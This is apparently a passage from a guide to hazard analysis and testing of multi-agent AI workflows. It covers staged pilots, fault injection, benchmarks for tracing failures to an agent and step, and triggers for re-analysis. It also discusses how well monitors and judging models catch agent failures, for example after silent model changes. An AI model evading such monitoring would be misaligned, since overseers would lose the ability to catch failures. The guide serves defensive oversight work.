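The original test of the payment worker failed on construct validity, because comparing two numbers doesn't show that an account is safe.

Because no single test has every kind of validity, the guide recommends four stages with growing exposure to real harm. Testers begin with simplified simulations for early clues about how the agents interact. They then move to a sandbox with realistic conditions but no connection to the outside. The third stage is a pilot, with real work on a small scale and extra human oversight. The last is full deployment, with monitoring for failures that nobody predicted. If one stage's results contradict those of the previous stage, the company should find out why before going further.

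For the invoice workflow, the pilot might cover 20 suppliers, with the finance officer approving every payment. The guide warns that a closely supervised pilot can hide problems that appear when supervision is reduced. If the officer stops three bad payments during the pilot, the company has lost nothing, but it should still count them as three failures of the workflow.

Simulations often run for a short time, give agents fewer tools than they will have in real use and feed them cleaner information. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the simulation resembles the real setting. They give no formula for the factor, so choosing it takes judgement. If a test finds no failures, any multiple of the observed rate is zero, so the company should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead. With a limit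 of 1% and a factor of three, it would plan for 3%.

To find rare failures, the guide recommends deliberately disturbing the system rather than repeating normal runs. Testers can withhold information from one agent, give two agents contradictory goals, interrupt a tool or add an agent that malfunctions. They should be independent of the developers, who are under deadline pressure. The guide also suggests rewording the agents' instructions without changing their meaning. If the failure rate jumps, the original result depended on the particular wording.

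Companies that use a language model to sort the test traces into passes and failures should first compare its verdicts with those of people who have read the same traces, and repeat the comparison whenever the workflow or the judging model changes. The test above doesn't need a judging model, because the simulated bank's log shows whether an order arrived.

### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

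Reading every trace by hand to find where a run went wrong becomes impractical as runs get longer, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*. Research on automated failure attribution tries to build programs that read the trace of a failed run and identify the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

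The standard benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 126 runs from automatically generated teams, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 from hand-built teams, averaging 51.6. According to its summary of the benchmark's early results, methods found the exact step in around 15% of runs with ten steps and in almost none with close to 100.

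Methods have improved a good deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the highest published scores for all 184 runs. Its program first works out which earlier steps each step takes information from. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the run and chooses among the candidates. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct ranking of films, but a second agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing it with another list, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the error to the comparison rather than to the retrieval or the final answer.

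The table gives the best results of these two methods. "Plain reading" means a model gets the whole trace and identifies the error in a single pass.

| Method and model | Runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading, GLM-5.2 | All 184 in Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | All 184 in Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DCFA, DeepSeek-R1-671B | The 126 short runs | – | 53.2% |
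| DCFA, GPT-5 | The 58 long runs | – | 24.1% |
| Plain reading, GLM-5.2 | 300 text runs in Who&When Pro | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 300 text runs in Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

These results depend on the test conditions. DCFA receives the correct answer to the task, which a company often won't have. Who&When Pro scores the responsible agent in only 89 runs, so the agent scores cover only those runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because an agent may act many times in a run. The agents in the original Who&When ran on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), so newer agents may fail in ways that are easier or harder to trace.

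Who&When Pro is a newer and much larger collection. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the collection's 12,326 failed runs were made by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only those that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. But plain reading finds the exact step four times as often in the Pro sample as in the original, so most of the difference in scores comes from the runs and not from better methods. A company that tests an attribution program on faults it inserted itself should expect worse results on failures that arise naturally.

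*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to what a hazard analyst does. It selects the handoffs that seem to matter and checks at each one whether the receiver introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error carries through to the final answer. On 1,228 failed runs, and without access to correct answers, BLADE identified the exact faulty step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than plain reading, depending on the group of runs. Information about which steps depended on which gave mixed results by itself, but adding the check of how each receiver used its information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four groups where the researchers tested it.

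An analyst can use such a program to decide which part of a long trace to read first. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the marked error in 72% of the Who&When runs. But these programs can't replace the search for loss scenarios. They start from a run already known to have failed, and the fraudulent payment looked like a success. They also look for a single decisive error, while the fraud came from two sets of instructions that did not fit together. A program that has to pick the earliest error might name the records worker.

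Wang and colleagues caution against using their results to assign accountability without human oversight. If a company disciplined a manager because a program had traced a failure to that manager's agent, it would be relying on a guess that is often wrong.

### What should reopen the analysis

A hazard analysis describes the workflow as it was when the analysis was done. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing defended a new subsystem in the 737 MAX by pointing to its good record in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that the pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. Similarly, an agent's good record with one company's invoices, or with last year's model, may not hold for another company's invoices or a newer model.

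| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | All measured failure rates, and what is known about shared errors | The fault tests, from zero, and the tests of the reviewer |
| New tool | The list of control actions | The arrows, then the unsafe actions and combinations that involve the tool |
| New type of agent | The control structure | All four steps for that agent and everything it exchanges messages with |
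| New owner | The responsibility table | The owner's powers and time, and who watches each assumption |
| New permission | Any constraint that relies on an agent being unable to act | The check of credentials, and the fault tests for that constraint |

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that providers can alter a hosted model, or route requests to a different system, without notice. To catch such changes, the company can record the model version with every run and repeat a small, fixed set of fault tests each night. Twenty runs are too few to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, but they will usually reveal a rise to 20%.

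Slow changes are harder to notice than new versions. Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls can weaken together as people make individually reasonable adjustments. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and never withdraw them, and they remove alerts that have not caught anything. The workload grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. These adjustments all respond to the same pressure and all reduce the margin for error. In the invoice workflow, the accounts manager might exempt one trusted supplier from the phone call, then ten, then all suppliers of more than five years' standing.

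No single exception would seem important enough to reopen the analysis, so the company needs limits on the totals. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and each reviewer's workload. For example, the company could have the analyst review the affected constraints when more than five exceptions are open or any one is over 90 days old.

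### How strong the evidence for the method is

Even if an analysis passes all these checks, a different method might have found more. Carlucci and colleagues came closest to comparing methods for agents when they applied STPA and two other systems-safety methods to the same coding-agent scenario.

| Method | What it examines | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Whether a plan for controlling the system is complete | Duties with no named controller, and a named authority to expand the agent's use but none to reduce it |
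| STPA | How control could become unsafe | An order to stop the agent that comes too late, because the warning or the decision was slow |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | How ordinary variation could combine into harm | Controls that weaken together, controls that no longer fit after a model change, and reviewers swayed by the agent's own explanation |

STPA alone would probably have given less attention to slow drift, which is a reason to add FRAM for a workflow that will run for years. The researchers suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. One team carried out all three analyses at a high level of abstraction, using public documents. The team did not count the hazards each method missed, so the study can't show which method works best. It also had no operational data to show whether any of the findings occur in practice, and FRAM in particular depends on observing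 how people actually work. FRAM also assumes that technology varies little, which is untrue of language models, so the team had to override that assumption.

The team rejected failure modes and effects analysis without trying it, for reasons that are mostly sound. On the invoice workflow, that method would handle a wrong digit in an account number well. In the usual version, the analyst would score the error's severity, frequency and chance of detection, which gives a ranking that STPA does not. Treating each handoff as a component would also let the method cover the loss of words such as "not yet confirmed". It would handle the fraud poorly, because neither the records worker nor the payment worker failed.

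Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of hazard analysis methods on agent workflows. The comparisons that Leveson and Thomas report date from 2018 or earlier, before such workflows existed, and the tests of STPA's two extensions come from aviation.

No one has measured how far analysts of agent workflows agree. A company can get a rough idea by having two people analyse the same part of the workflow separately. Suppose one finds 24 loss scenarios, the other finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists, so that together they have found 30. The second analyst found half of the first one's scenarios, so by a method that ecologists use to count animals, the second analyst's 18 are about half of all the scenarios. That makes about 36 in total, of which both analysts missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because two analysts with similar training tend to miss the same difficult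 scenarios. If the lists hardly overlap, the analysis isn't finished.

### Drafting the analysis with a language model

STPA takes a lot of work, much of it asking the same four questions about every control action. A language model can do this quickly. Carlucci and colleagues had one model draft loss scenarios and another sort them into groups, but they caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

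*Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents a tool that divides the work more strictly between the model and ordinary code. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Code then creates one blank entry for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a combination. Other code checks for faults such as vague wording and unverified safety standards. The tool won't export a finished report while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason.

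Across an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. These counts don't measure how many of the listed actions were correct or how many real hazards the models missed. The study has no baseline from human experts, so it can't establish that the tool's analyses are as good as an engineer's.

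The researchers applied STPA to the tool itself and derived eight rules for running it. They then checked whether models analysing the tool would arrive at the same rules. A pair of stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered three. This is some evidence that a weak model leaves out whole topics, though the check searched for keywords, and longer texts tended to score higher.

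Twenty-one principles written specifically for the task raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, which favours their own tool. To their credit, they also report that an early run suggested stronger instructions made the tool cover more of the eight rules, but when they repeated it under controlled settings, the version with no instructions covered the most.

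A review of a draft from such a tool should start with the entries marked "not applicable". In the tests, one model's answers broke off in eight places, and the tool recorded each as not applicable. The log shows what happened, but someone reading only the finished table could mistake these entries for considered judgements. Each entry also covers only one controller's action. The tool instructs the model to consider interactions but has no entry that requires it to do so, so the analyst still has to build the tables of combinations. If the drafting model also runs the agents, a second person should check the draft without seeing the model's reasoning, because the model may overlook the same problems in the analysis that it overlooks in the work.
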